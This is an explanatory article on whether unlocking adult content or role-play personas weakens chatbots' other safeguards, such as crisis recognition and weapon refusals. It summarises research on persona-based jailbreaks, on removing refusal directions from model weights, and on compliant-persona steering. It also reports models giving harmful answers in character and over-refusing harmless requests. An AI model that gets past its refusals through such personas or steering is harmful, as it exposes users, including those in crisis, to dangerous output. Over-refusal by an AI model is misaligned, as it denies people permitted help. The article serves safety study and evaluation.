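# How unlocking one content permission degrades other safety behaviors in chatbots

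## Content permissions and the safeguards around them

A content permission is a setting that allows a chatbot to produce a kind of output that is off by default, such as sexual text or violent role-play. Chatbot makers grant these permissions individually or in bundles called permission tiers, which go to a class of users or developers, such as verified adults. These chatbots also have unrelated protections. They decline requests for weapon-making instructions, and they should notice when a user may be suicidal and respond with suitable help, which is known as crisis recognition. Turning on a permission should not affect these other protections, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

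Suppose an adult turns on romantic role-play and spends several weeks writing a love story with a partner played by the chatbot. The setting works as intended. Then the user, still writing in character, says there is no point in living any longer. The permission was meant to cover romance and perhaps explicit sex, not a possible sign of suicide risk. The chatbot should still treat the line as possibly true of the user, step out of the romance to respond, and tell the user where to get help. It should also still refuse to explain how to build a weapon, whether or not it is speaking as the partner. If the user is actually fifteen, an age check should have kept romantic role-play off from the start.

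OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This small share still amounts to 1,500 people in every million. OpenAI cautions that events this rare are hard to measure, and the figure does not separate role-play from ordinary chat.

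A ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process, according to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT then cuts the history and keeps the newest and most relevant parts. In a story that runs for weeks, a remark from the first week about a lost job may be gone by the time the character despairs, while a permission stored as an account setting remains in force.

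### Who can grant a permission

In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, an order it calls the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. A rule's level of authority therefore determines who can switch it off. The examples below come from the October 2025 text.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
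| Root | Nobody, short of OpenAI rewriting the Spec | No sexual content involving minors; no encouragement of self-harm |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or by the user's age | No erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as science, news or art |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | A shop's assistant may not give away free shipping |
| User | The person chatting, by asking outright | No gratuitous abuse, unless the user asks for a roast |
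| Guideline | The person chatting, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Some permissions are so minor that people grant them to themselves without noticing, as the pirate example shows. The rule against erotica, however, is set at system level, so neither a developer nor a user can lift it by asking. Romance without explicit sex needs no special permission. OpenAI's example of a good answer to a request for an explicit story is a suggestive one. In the same document, OpenAI said it was exploring a "grown-up mode", an idea that later became ChatGPT's planned adult mode.

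OpenAI also automates part of the decision. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes an age-prediction model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 experience, a more restrictive permission tier that adults can leave by verifying their age.

A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models sends instructions through an API, and the model cannot verify whether there is an end user separate from the developer. It has to rely on whatever the developer writes about its audience. OpenAI promises that customization and personalization in its own products should never override any principle above the guideline level, but it only encourages developers to do the same. Read strictly, this promise is tighter than the chain of command, which lets users explicitly override user-level rules.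 The other company's companion app is not covered by the promise, though the root rules still bind the model there.

### The layers a permission passes through

Chatbots have two broad kinds of safeguards. A model-level safeguard is safe behavior that the company has trained into the model. A system-level safeguard is a component outside the model, such as a classifier (a program that scores text for a given kind of harm), a router that hands the conversation to another model, or an age check. Permitting one topic can weaken protections for another wherever both depend on the same safeguard, and topics share more safeguards than the written rules suggest.

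Content permissions and the safeguards around them overlap most in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as erotic content, privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written policy on which outputs are safe. In the first stage, the researchers put the policy into the prompt, collect a model's reasoning and answers, and filter out the unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining answers with the policy deleted from the prompt. The trained model therefore carries the policy in its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and doesn't need the text at run time.

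In the second stage a scoring system gives each answer two marks between 0 and 1. One, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to its category's policy. The other, *h*, measures helpfulness, which an answer can earn by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Under a policy that bars erotica, an explicit love scene might, to use invented numbers, score *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A suggestive scene might score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards suggestion. If the company rewrites the policy to allow the explicit scene, its *s* rises to 1 and its reward to 0.9. The self-harm policy hasn't changed, but the new round of training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers to suicidal users. The formula does nothing to preserve those answers unless the training data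 also include such conversations.

A permission in the system prompt, the text that the model's maker or a developer places before the conversation, can affect replies on other topics because the model generates each reply from its entire context. A line that permits romance, or assigns the model the part of a devoted partner, is still in the context when the user mentions suicide or asks about explosives. No mechanism confines the line to its intended topic. A model can learn to apply it narrowly, but it can fail to do so.

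Classifiers are easier to separate from a model's other safety behaviors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that August's ChatGPT models, describes an additional system-level safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. A company could switch off such a safeguard for verified adults without changing the model's weights. But a filter that blocks explicit scenes also prevents long explicit stories, along with any crisis that might arise in one. Once the filter is off, those conversations can happen, and crisis recognition has to work in a setting for which it may have had little training.

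Routing is designed to work across topics. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In the role-play case, the router could switch the conversation to a safer model even if the model playing the partner responded badly, provided that the router classifies the despairing line as sensitive. If its training has led it to treat fiction as harmless, it would miss the line too, and the backup would fail.

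The age check is the most widely shared layer, since a single estimate sets the rules for many subjects. For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI applies stricter thresholds on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and it trains the model not to engage them in romantic role-play. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, the company announced on October 30, 2026 that users it takes for teenagers would also get more limited answers on weapons and security systems, even when the chat looks innocent. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, none of these restrictions apply.

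### The rules as written

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions and judged that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the red-line principles, OpenAI's top-level commitments, were entirely unchanged. Those principles include the promise about customization in ChatGPT.

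Under the October 2025 text, no tier may turn off the root rules. These rules bar sexual content involving minors, actionable instructions for dangerous or illicit acts, support for violent extremism, and hateful content aimed at protected groups. They also bar encouraging or enabling self-harm, which bears directly on the role-play case. The self-harm rule applies when context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user has stated no intent, and it requires a supportive answer that points to people and resources that can help. On paper, then, romance and crisis recognition are governed at different levels, so OpenAI can allow erotica for some adults but has no provision for withdrawing crisis support from anyone.

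OpenAI can change a rule's level of authority. In the 2026 revision it demoted its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level, and Mowshowitz noticed that the stated purpose of root rules now puts less weight on preventing physical harm. Neither change directly concerns self-harm, and the chain of command is unchanged, so the self-harm rule has probably kept its level. A developer who relies on that rule should still check the current text.

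The revision also added a subsection on context, which covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend, Newsroom America reported. For the user in the love story, weeks of shared fiction are evidence that a dark line belongs to the plot, but a lonely person may also have left signs of real trouble during those weeks. A model that weighs all of this should do better than one that reads only the last message.

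OpenAI's written rules are stricter for teenagers. The under-18 principles, which cover ages 13 to 17, call for extra care in areas including self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualized role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities and disordered eating. They put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI tightens the rules on romance and crisis response together, tacitly admitting that the two tend to occur together.

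Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for the model and uses the text directly in training. Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest Spec has widened this contrast. If a model's care for a suicidal user and its refusal to help with a weapon both come from one trained character, then good character may carry over into situations that no rule covers. But a permission that replaces that character, as a role-play persona might, would put everything that depends on it at risk. Both predictions are inferences from the design and need to be tested by experiment.

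Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Anyone using the constitution to assess a specialized product would first need to know which model the product runs on.

A developer interface can also offer a separate filter setting for each harm category, so that a developer can loosen the filter for sexual content without changing the one for dangerous content. Of all the arrangements, this one looks the most like a set of independent switches, but only the filters are independent. The developer will usually also write a system prompt describing a seductive character or an adult audience, and the model receives that prompt whatever the topic. Separate filters also do not guarantee that the model will recognize a crisis. A filter can block a harmful reply to a suicidal user, but it cannot provide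 the helpful reply that the user needs.

All of these texts state intentions. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says much the same of Claude and its constitution. A rule that no tier may turn off a protection defines what a tier is allowed to do, but it does not show whether models still apply the protection when a tier is on.

### Why companies grant permissions at all

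Keeping every rule strict avoids the risk that loosening one will weaken others, but it also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Over-refusal, or declining a request that is harmless or allowed, leaves an adult without a legal story, a novelist without a believable villain and a teacher without a classroom example. OpenAI's Spec classifies several such refusals as violations, including declining to explain sexual intercourse in a biological context. It also permits quoting a short piece of extremist propaganda for a user who wants to learn why it is harmful.

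The argument from autonomy applies beyond these cases. In March 2026 OpenAI defended the chain of command by saying that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Many users and developers had asked for a grown-up mode after the first Model Spec appeared in 2024, and adults can read or write explicit fiction almost anywhere else. When the age system cannot reliably determine whether a user is an adult, it defaults to the under-18 experience. This restricts some adults, who must then verify their age to regain the access other adults already have.

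There is also evidence that a stricter chatbot is not necessarily a safer one. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that policy allows. They tested both on roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, covering topics such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. The second version was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones, and more helpful overall. The researchers all worked at OpenAI and judged their own method with an AI grader, so the size of the gain deserves some caution, but its direction is plausible. A blunt refusal is also a poor response to a person in crisis, who isn't protected when a chatbot shuts down at the first dark sentence.

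### Four kinds of change

When a chatbot behaves worse after a permission arrives, the cause could be one of several things, and each calls for a different repair.

A direct effect is the change a permission is meant to produce, such as the chatbot flirting when romantic role-play is on. Spillover is a change in safety behavior outside the content the permission covers. For example, the chatbot keeps flirting after the user mentions suicide. In an access failure, the permission works as designed but reaches the wrong person, as when a wrong age estimate gives a fifteen-year-old access to romantic role-play. A general model change affects users regardless of their settings. For example, the company releases a new model, and crisis responses get worse even for users who never changed the permission.

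Spillover from a content permission is easy to confuse with general changes between models. In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol, a new ChatGPT model, with the one it replaced, testing both without system-level safeguards. The models did not differ significantly in most categories of disallowed content, but they did on gore and disallowed sexual content. In simulated long conversations, the new model also did significantly worse on self-harm. These results cannot show that looser handling of sexual content weakened crisis handling, because OpenAI compared two models, not one model with a permission on and off. Its live experiments also showed no increase in bad responses on self-harm, a discrepancy the company said it would investigate.

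Measuring spillover requires holding the model still. Let A be the permission and B a topic outside it. Then

spillover from A to B = (safe-response rate on B with A on) − (safe-response rate on B with A off)

Both rates must come from the same model version, with the same test conversations on B and the same assumptions about the user's age. A negative number means the permission weakened the protection. The number can also be positive if the model becomes more careful when it detects an adult context.

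OpenAI scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. If a model with that baseline fell to 88% when romantic role-play was on, spillover would be −3 percentage points, or 30 more failures in every 1,000 such conversations. With 1,000 separate conversations in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a loss of that size would only just stand out from chance, and a smaller test could miss it.

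The definition of "safe" should also depend on the topic. A refusal counts as safe when the topic is weapons, but a refusal alone is not enough when the topic is suicide, because the chatbot has to notice the danger and respond with suitable help. Suppose a filter blocks the whole love story while the permission is off. If the scorer counts every blocked conversation as safe, the permission will seem to have caused all the failures that appear once the story can run. If the scorer instead checks whether the user got help, the blocked conversations also fail, and the measured spillover shrinks.

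## What assigning a role does to refusals

A prompt that permits romantic role-play usually also includes a persona. The developer or user writes it to describe the character or manner the chatbot should adopt. If the chatbot then mishandles an unrelated request, the cause may be the persona rather than the permission. Most of the relevant experiments change only the persona.

Studies of role assignment use the same subtraction that measures spillover, but with a role in place of the permission. They compare a chatbot's refusal rates with and without the role, on harmful requests and sometimes on harmless ones too. Assigning a role has raised refusal rates for both kinds of request in some studies and lowered them in others.

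### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tracked the effect of a role over very long conversations in *Persistent Personas?*. The seven models they tested were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the sitcom manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The system message described the character and told the model to stay in it, even if someone asked whether it was an AI. For comparison, each model also held the same conversations with no persona.

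The conversations ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. In the persona-directed conversations, an interviewer asked the character about its childhood, fears and favorite books. In the goal-oriented ones, the questions came from real users who wanted things like a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a test question at each cut. For example, a model might play Lestat for sixty rounds and then get a question about killing someone.

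The test questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 that matches harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as "How do I kill a python script?"

At the start, the models answered more of the harmful questions in character than without a persona, but they also refused more of the harmless ones. The role made them worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, rather than more willing to answer questions in general.

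As the conversations went on, the models refused harmful questions more often, until they matched or passed the no-persona baseline. Refusals of harmless requests rose during the interviews and fell during the practical conversations, but stayed above the baseline in both. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, helped to stage a massacre for a TV show when asked at the start of the conversation, but refused the same harmless request after 102 rounds.

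Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the models gradually stop playing the character. Their answers became less faithful to the persona and more like those of the ordinary assistant, and the word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. As the conversation gets longer, the few lines that describe the character may have less influence. But this can't be the whole explanation. The models stayed in character better in the interviews than in the practical conversations, yet they refused harmful questions more often late in the interviews.

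If fading does account for much of the recovery, there is little reason to expect the same recovery in a companion mode, which is designed to keep one character going. The researchers suggest helping models stay in character by retrieving only the relevant parts of the history along with the persona description. This might also preserve the weaker refusals of the opening rounds, though the study did not test that.

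Compared with the baseline, the models playing a character answered more harmful questions in every safety category except discrimination. The paper gives no percentages by category, so it is unclear which category worsened most. Over-refusal also grew in every category as the conversations went on, most of all for questions seeking information about public or fictional people. For example, when asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the teenager Juno MacGuff refused to give out anyone's address, "especially not a famous mouse's". Without a persona, it answered that she lives in Toontown.

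These results probably overstate the harm. The AI judge counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, so jokes and evasions counted as answers. It applied this rule consistently, agreeing with a human on 98% of a sample of 50. When asked how to shoot a politician, the model playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the man's failings instead, which was safe but still lowered the refusal rate. One of the questions classed as harmful only asks what kind of drug crack is. Other replies were plainly bad, including one in which the model, playing Lestat, described how to hurt someone.

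Larger models showed a smaller gap between persona and baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed model in the test, still had one.

### Careless and careful characters

A fictional character comes with a plot and a past as well as a personality. To isolate personality, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, wrote 25 descriptions of about 50 words each, based on the five broad traits that psychologists use. They put each description in the system prompt and sent the model about 380 test prompts across eight domains, including medicine, finance, cybersecurity, violence and privacy.

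Averaged over the personas, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 17% on Llama 3.1 8B to 32% on Gemma 3 27B, with two Qwen 3.5 models in between. Llama without a persona gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time. The averages depend heavily on the choice of personas, which were extreme and included a psychopath and a narcissist, so the differences between personas are more useful. Llama gave unsafe answers 41.4% of the time as a character low in conscientiousness (careless and impulsive) and 3.8% as a rule-following, cooperative one, barely above its rate with no persona.

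The personas ranked in a similar order from safest to most dangerous on all four models. Careless personas therefore seem to be a hazard across models when assigned in the prompt, though Li and colleagues got a very different order when they changed the models' internal states directly. Two models that write out their reasoning before answering still gave unsafe answers 21.5% and 23.3% of the time with a persona in the system prompt.

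A developer writing a romantic partner might well choose "reckless" or "spontaneous" for the story, without thinking about cybersecurity. These results suggest that such a word can also affect whether the chatbot refuses cybersecurity requests.

Li and colleagues also tried adding five harmless sample exchanges in which the character behaved as described. The share of unsafe responses fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma, but only by three to six percentage points on the Qwen models. Sample exchanges with no persona also lowered Llama's rate slightly, so part of the benefit comes from showing the model any harmless conversation. The harmless talk before the dangerous question in the hundred-round conversations may have had a similar effect. If so, a test that asks its harmful question in the first message measures some models when they are most likely to respond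 unsafely.

A persona can also make a model more careful. For *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) wrote twelve personas, including a "Safety Monitor" that looks for potential harm in each request. Adding this persona to the prompt raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to talk models out of their safeguards. The full description of about 150 tokens (word pieces) worked better than the label "You are a safety monitor" alone, which raised the refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

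The test used only 79 prompts, so the larger gain comes to 14 extra refusals. A fuller comparison by model, with slightly different figures, shows how uneven the effect was:

| Model | No persona | Average of all 12 personas | Persona matched to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% | 53.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 17.7% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

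The two models in the last row learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, and according to Hu and colleagues, that training erased their earlier safety training. The cautious persona in the prompt therefore had no safeguard left to strengthen, and a persona can't replace one that the model has lost.

In the average column, personas changed refusals by only one to three points. Opposite effects may cancel out in that average, because the twelve personas include both the Safety Monitor and a "Compliant" persona whose description favors action over refusal.

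The Safety Monitor's description tells the model to hold firm against harmful content, so much of the gain may come from that instruction rather than from the role. The study did not measure over-refusal, and each model generally judged its own refusals. Expert personas also lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6% to 68.0% even with the shortest descriptions.

To keep the persona's benefits without its drawbacks, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, which trains a small add-on to imitate the persona's better answers and a gate that turns the add-on on or off for each question. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate activated the add-on for 73% to 78% of safety-test prompts but only about 6% of knowledge questions. A gate can thus partly confine a role's influence to the topics where it helps. However, the safety gain was smaller than with the persona in the prompt. Qwen's refusal rate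 on JailbreakBench rose to 62.0%, and Llama's did not change.

Models can also become more compliant when their role makes them junior to the character making a request. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, with one character making an unsafe request of the other. All six models complied more often when the request came from the senior character, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5's rate rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. The study has no version without roles, so it can't show whether role-play itself raised compliance. Some of its unsafe requests are also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

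In the same study, a prompt that described the effect and told the model to avoid it reduced GPT-5's compliance to 0.3% or less, regardless of who was asking, but Llama 3.1 8B still complied 5% to 7% of the time. Such an instruction seems worth trying for a companion whose character is to please the user, but a developer would have to test it on the model the product uses.

### Does any role at all have an effect?

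An experiment from September 2026 raises the possibility that the content of a role sometimes doesn't matter, although it seems to in all the studies above. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models. In one of them, the minimal-group experiment, people are sorted into groups on a trivial basis, such as a coin flip or a taste in paintings, and then divide points between the groups. Bose gave it to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

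In the textbook version of the experiment, which the prompt named, the model refused to take part 23.8% of the time without a persona. A one-sentence persona lowered the rate to 2.5% when it was warm and cooperative, and to 1.9% when it was skeptical and comfortable disagreeing. Both personas also cut refusals sharply in Bose's three other versions, which hid the experiment's name, used invented groups, or did both.

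Opposite characters had nearly the same effect, so agreeableness can't explain it. Bose suggests that having any identity may be enough to produce the effect, but cautions that the experiment doesn't establish this. A fair test would assign a role with no traits, such as a bare name, but Bose has not run one.

Li and colleagues' Llama results are evidence against a general version of the idea. Their rule-following character had an identity and a full description, yet the model gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate as with no persona. On that model, the traits raised the rate of unsafe answers, rather than the identity itself. Both findings can be right, since they concern different models and very different requests. Bose's personas mostly reduced over-refusal, because dividing points between imaginary groups harms nobody. An identity might make a model less likely to refuse a harmless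 classroom exercise without making it more likely to help with a crime.

Even for harmless requests, studies disagree on whether assigning a role raises or lowers refusals. Bose's personas reduced them, while the fictional characters used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues increased them. Those characters had long descriptions and instructions never to break role, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two kinds of persona on the same model.

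Some of the apparent effect of personas may come from other details of the test. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured over-refusal in 16 models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, across several tasks and nine wordings of each prompt. Some personas raised over-refusal in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models, and the paper concludes that earlier work overestimated it. These personas were bare social labels used in simple text-classification tasks, which is very different from playing a character such as a seductive vampire. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Bose's persona sentences, because each was tested in only one wording.

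### Role-play as an attack

People also assign roles specifically to get past a model's safeguards. By 2023, researchers had shown that assigning a chatbot a role could make it more toxic and serve as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety training.

Assigning a role also reduced refusals in some slightly later models. *PersonaHate* (2026), a project that generates hate speech to train detection systems, compared direct requests for hateful text with requests that included a persona, using 3,400 prompts per condition for each model. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the direct requests and 29.5% of those with a persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate fell from 100% to 79.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 100% to 87.7%. Discrimination was the only category in which refusals held up in the hundred-round conversations, but these results show that the exception doesn't extend to every model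 or every kind of request.

*PersonaHate* counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but personas can refuse without using them, as Juno did when asked for Minnie Mouse's address. Bose's software at first missed all the refusals in the points experiment because the model used curly apostrophes and the list of phrases had straight ones. Mistakes like these could inflate the drop in refusals, though they are unlikely to explain a fall of 67 points.

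The crude version of the attack has nearly stopped working on stronger models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates, some of them role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A single persuasive rewording, with role-play among several strategies, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The study doesn't report role-play separately, and it tested the models without the filters of a finished product.

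The success rate of role-play attacks is a poor estimate of how a model behaves in a romantic role-play. Attackers adopt a role to disguise a request, and safety training can teach a model to recognize such requests. Companion app users want the role-play itself, which may last for weeks, and a dangerous question may come up without any plan or disguise. A model can therefore resist nearly every role-play attack and still answer such a question worse in character than out of it.

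### From a persona to a permission

These studies show that a role in the prompt can change refusals on subjects the role never mentions. Refusals can increase or decrease, depending on the character, the model, and how much harmless conversation has come before. The studies don't show that a content permission has the same effect, because a chatbot can have either one without the other. The HAL 9000 role didn't include permission to write gore, and an adult can ask the ordinary assistant for an explicit story without giving it a character. When refusals get worse after a company launches adult role-play, the persona might account for the whole change. If so, withdrawing the permission but keeping the character would fix nothing. To find out, an experiment would need to vary the persona, the scenario and the rules about output separately.

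The evidence also concerns personas set by a prompt, which can be removed. Fine-tuning a model for role-play changes its weights, so the effect on refusals may persist after the character is removed.

The gap in evidence is wider for crisis recognition, because these tests measure only refusals and unsafe answers. A chatbot given a persona could refuse everything it refused before and still fail to recognize that a user is suicidal. Only long companion conversations with distressed users can show whether this happens.

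## How a persona overrides refusal inside the model

A chatbot that refuses less often when playing a character may have stopped recognizing harmful requests, or it may still recognize them and answer anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, because the reply looks the same in both cases. Researchers can investigate further in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and change while the model runs. The models they have studied mostly still recognize harmful requests but fail to refuse them. Most of those models are small, though, and the experiments tested personas and attack prompts rather than content permissions.

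### Finding a direction

A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state for that token, a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which a trait, such as refusal, grows stronger or weaker.

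To find a direction, researchers need two sets of prompts that differ in the trait. They run the model on both sets, record the state at the same layer and position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (mean state on set A) − (mean state on set B)

If set A holds harmful requests and set B harmless ones, averaging each set removes most of the variation between individual prompts and leaves the differences between the sets. These include any accidental differences, so if the harmful requests all happen to be shorter, d will partly represent length.

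Researchers can then steer the model, which means changing its behavior by adding or removing the direction while it runs. To add it, they change the state h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the direction, they shrink d to length 1, call the result u, and subtract whatever part of the state lies along it:

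h′ = h − (h · u)u

The dot product h · u measures how far the state h extends along u. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), adding 2u gives (5, 4), and removing the component along u gives (0, 4). The second coordinate stays 4 because its axis is at a right angle to u.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing the direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

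The system prompt still affected Llama-2 7B's answers after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from its weights. The model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. That prompt contains safety guidelines, but the researchers doubt that its content alone explains the gap.

The same subtraction works for character traits. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method automatically extracts the direction from just a plain description of the trait. Developers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait during a conversation, to strengthen or weaken it, or to detect shifts in character after further training.

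Such directions exist because a model learns many characters before it learns to be an assistant. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how early training on large amounts of text gives a model a range of roles and attitudes. Later training makes the helpful assistant the default, but the other characters remain in the weights, and a prompt can bring them out.

### A compliant persona suppresses refusal

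Refusal and persona directions came from separate lines of research. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested how the two interact. They built a "compliant" persona direction from two sets of eight system instructions, one telling the model to give complete, direct answers and the other telling it to withhold, deflect or refuse. They paired each instruction with 15 questions, kept about 200 suitable responses per set, and averaged the model's internal states at the last token before each response began.

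They then added this direction at layer 20 while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 313 harmful prompts. In some runs they also removed it, at the same layer or a later one.

| Change to the model | Llama refuses | Llama complies | Llama output is degenerate | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Add the compliant persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
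| Add it, then remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Add it, then remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Adding the persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, and removing it at layer 20 brought them back to 96.8%. This is a limited test because the removal came immediately after the addition, before any later layer could process the persona. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the persona by then. Removing it there still restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%.

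Steering made Llama refuse less often, but only 42.2% of its steered outputs counted as real compliance. Another 56.2% were degenerate, meaning they neither refused nor gave harmful content and were typically incoherent or off-topic. An AI judge scored how much harmful information the steered answers leaked, giving an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 3. The steered model still answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, so steering had not broken it altogether.

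The effect on Qwen was smaller. Its refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, and a quarter of its outputs were degenerate before any steering.

In Llama, the direction for the compliant persona is nearly at a right angle to the direction for refusal. Zhong and Li measured the cosine of the angle between them to test whether adding the persona simply subtracts refusal. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 means that they are at a right angle, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. The result was −0.18, an angle of about 100 degrees, so a push of 10 units along the persona direction subtracts only 1.8 units along the refusal direction, and nearly all of the push goes in other directions. Simple cancellation would need a cosine near −1.

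A small overlap with the refusal direction can still matter. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models along traits such as openness and sycophancy, then tried simple jailbreaks. In five of the six, attacks succeeded more often when the trait's direction opposed refusal more strongly, with correlations between cosine similarity and attack success of −0.92 to −0.95. In their linear fit for Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the cosine from 0 to −0.18 adds about 23 percentage points to the attack success rate for each unit of steering strength. Removing the part of a trait's direction that lay along refusal reduced its effect on safety. Zhong and Li did not try this with their compliant persona, so the small overlap may explain part of that persona's effect on refusal.

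Zhong and Li's own explanation is that the model still computes a refusal signal, but the persona acts as a gate that keeps it from reaching the output. As evidence, they added the refusal direction back while the persona was active. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised Llama's refusals to 65.5%, but adding it at layer 14 raised them only to 2.6%, which is consistent with a gate that blocks signals added before it. The layer 14 result is weak evidence, though, because adding refusal that early seems to interfere with refusal even without the persona. When they removed the persona at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9% of requests, but only 31.9% if they had also added the refusal direction at layer 14.

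The experiment also didn't include a run that added a random direction of the same size, so we can't tell how much any strong push at layer 20 would reduce refusals. Half of the instructions that define the compliant persona tell the model to be evasive or refuse, so the resulting direction is closer to a general willingness to answer than to a character like a romantic partner.

The angle between the persona and refusal directions also depends on the type of model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the persona direction introduced by a role-play prompt opposes refusal in non-transformer models but aligns with it in transformers. Its proposed defense therefore adjusts both directions.

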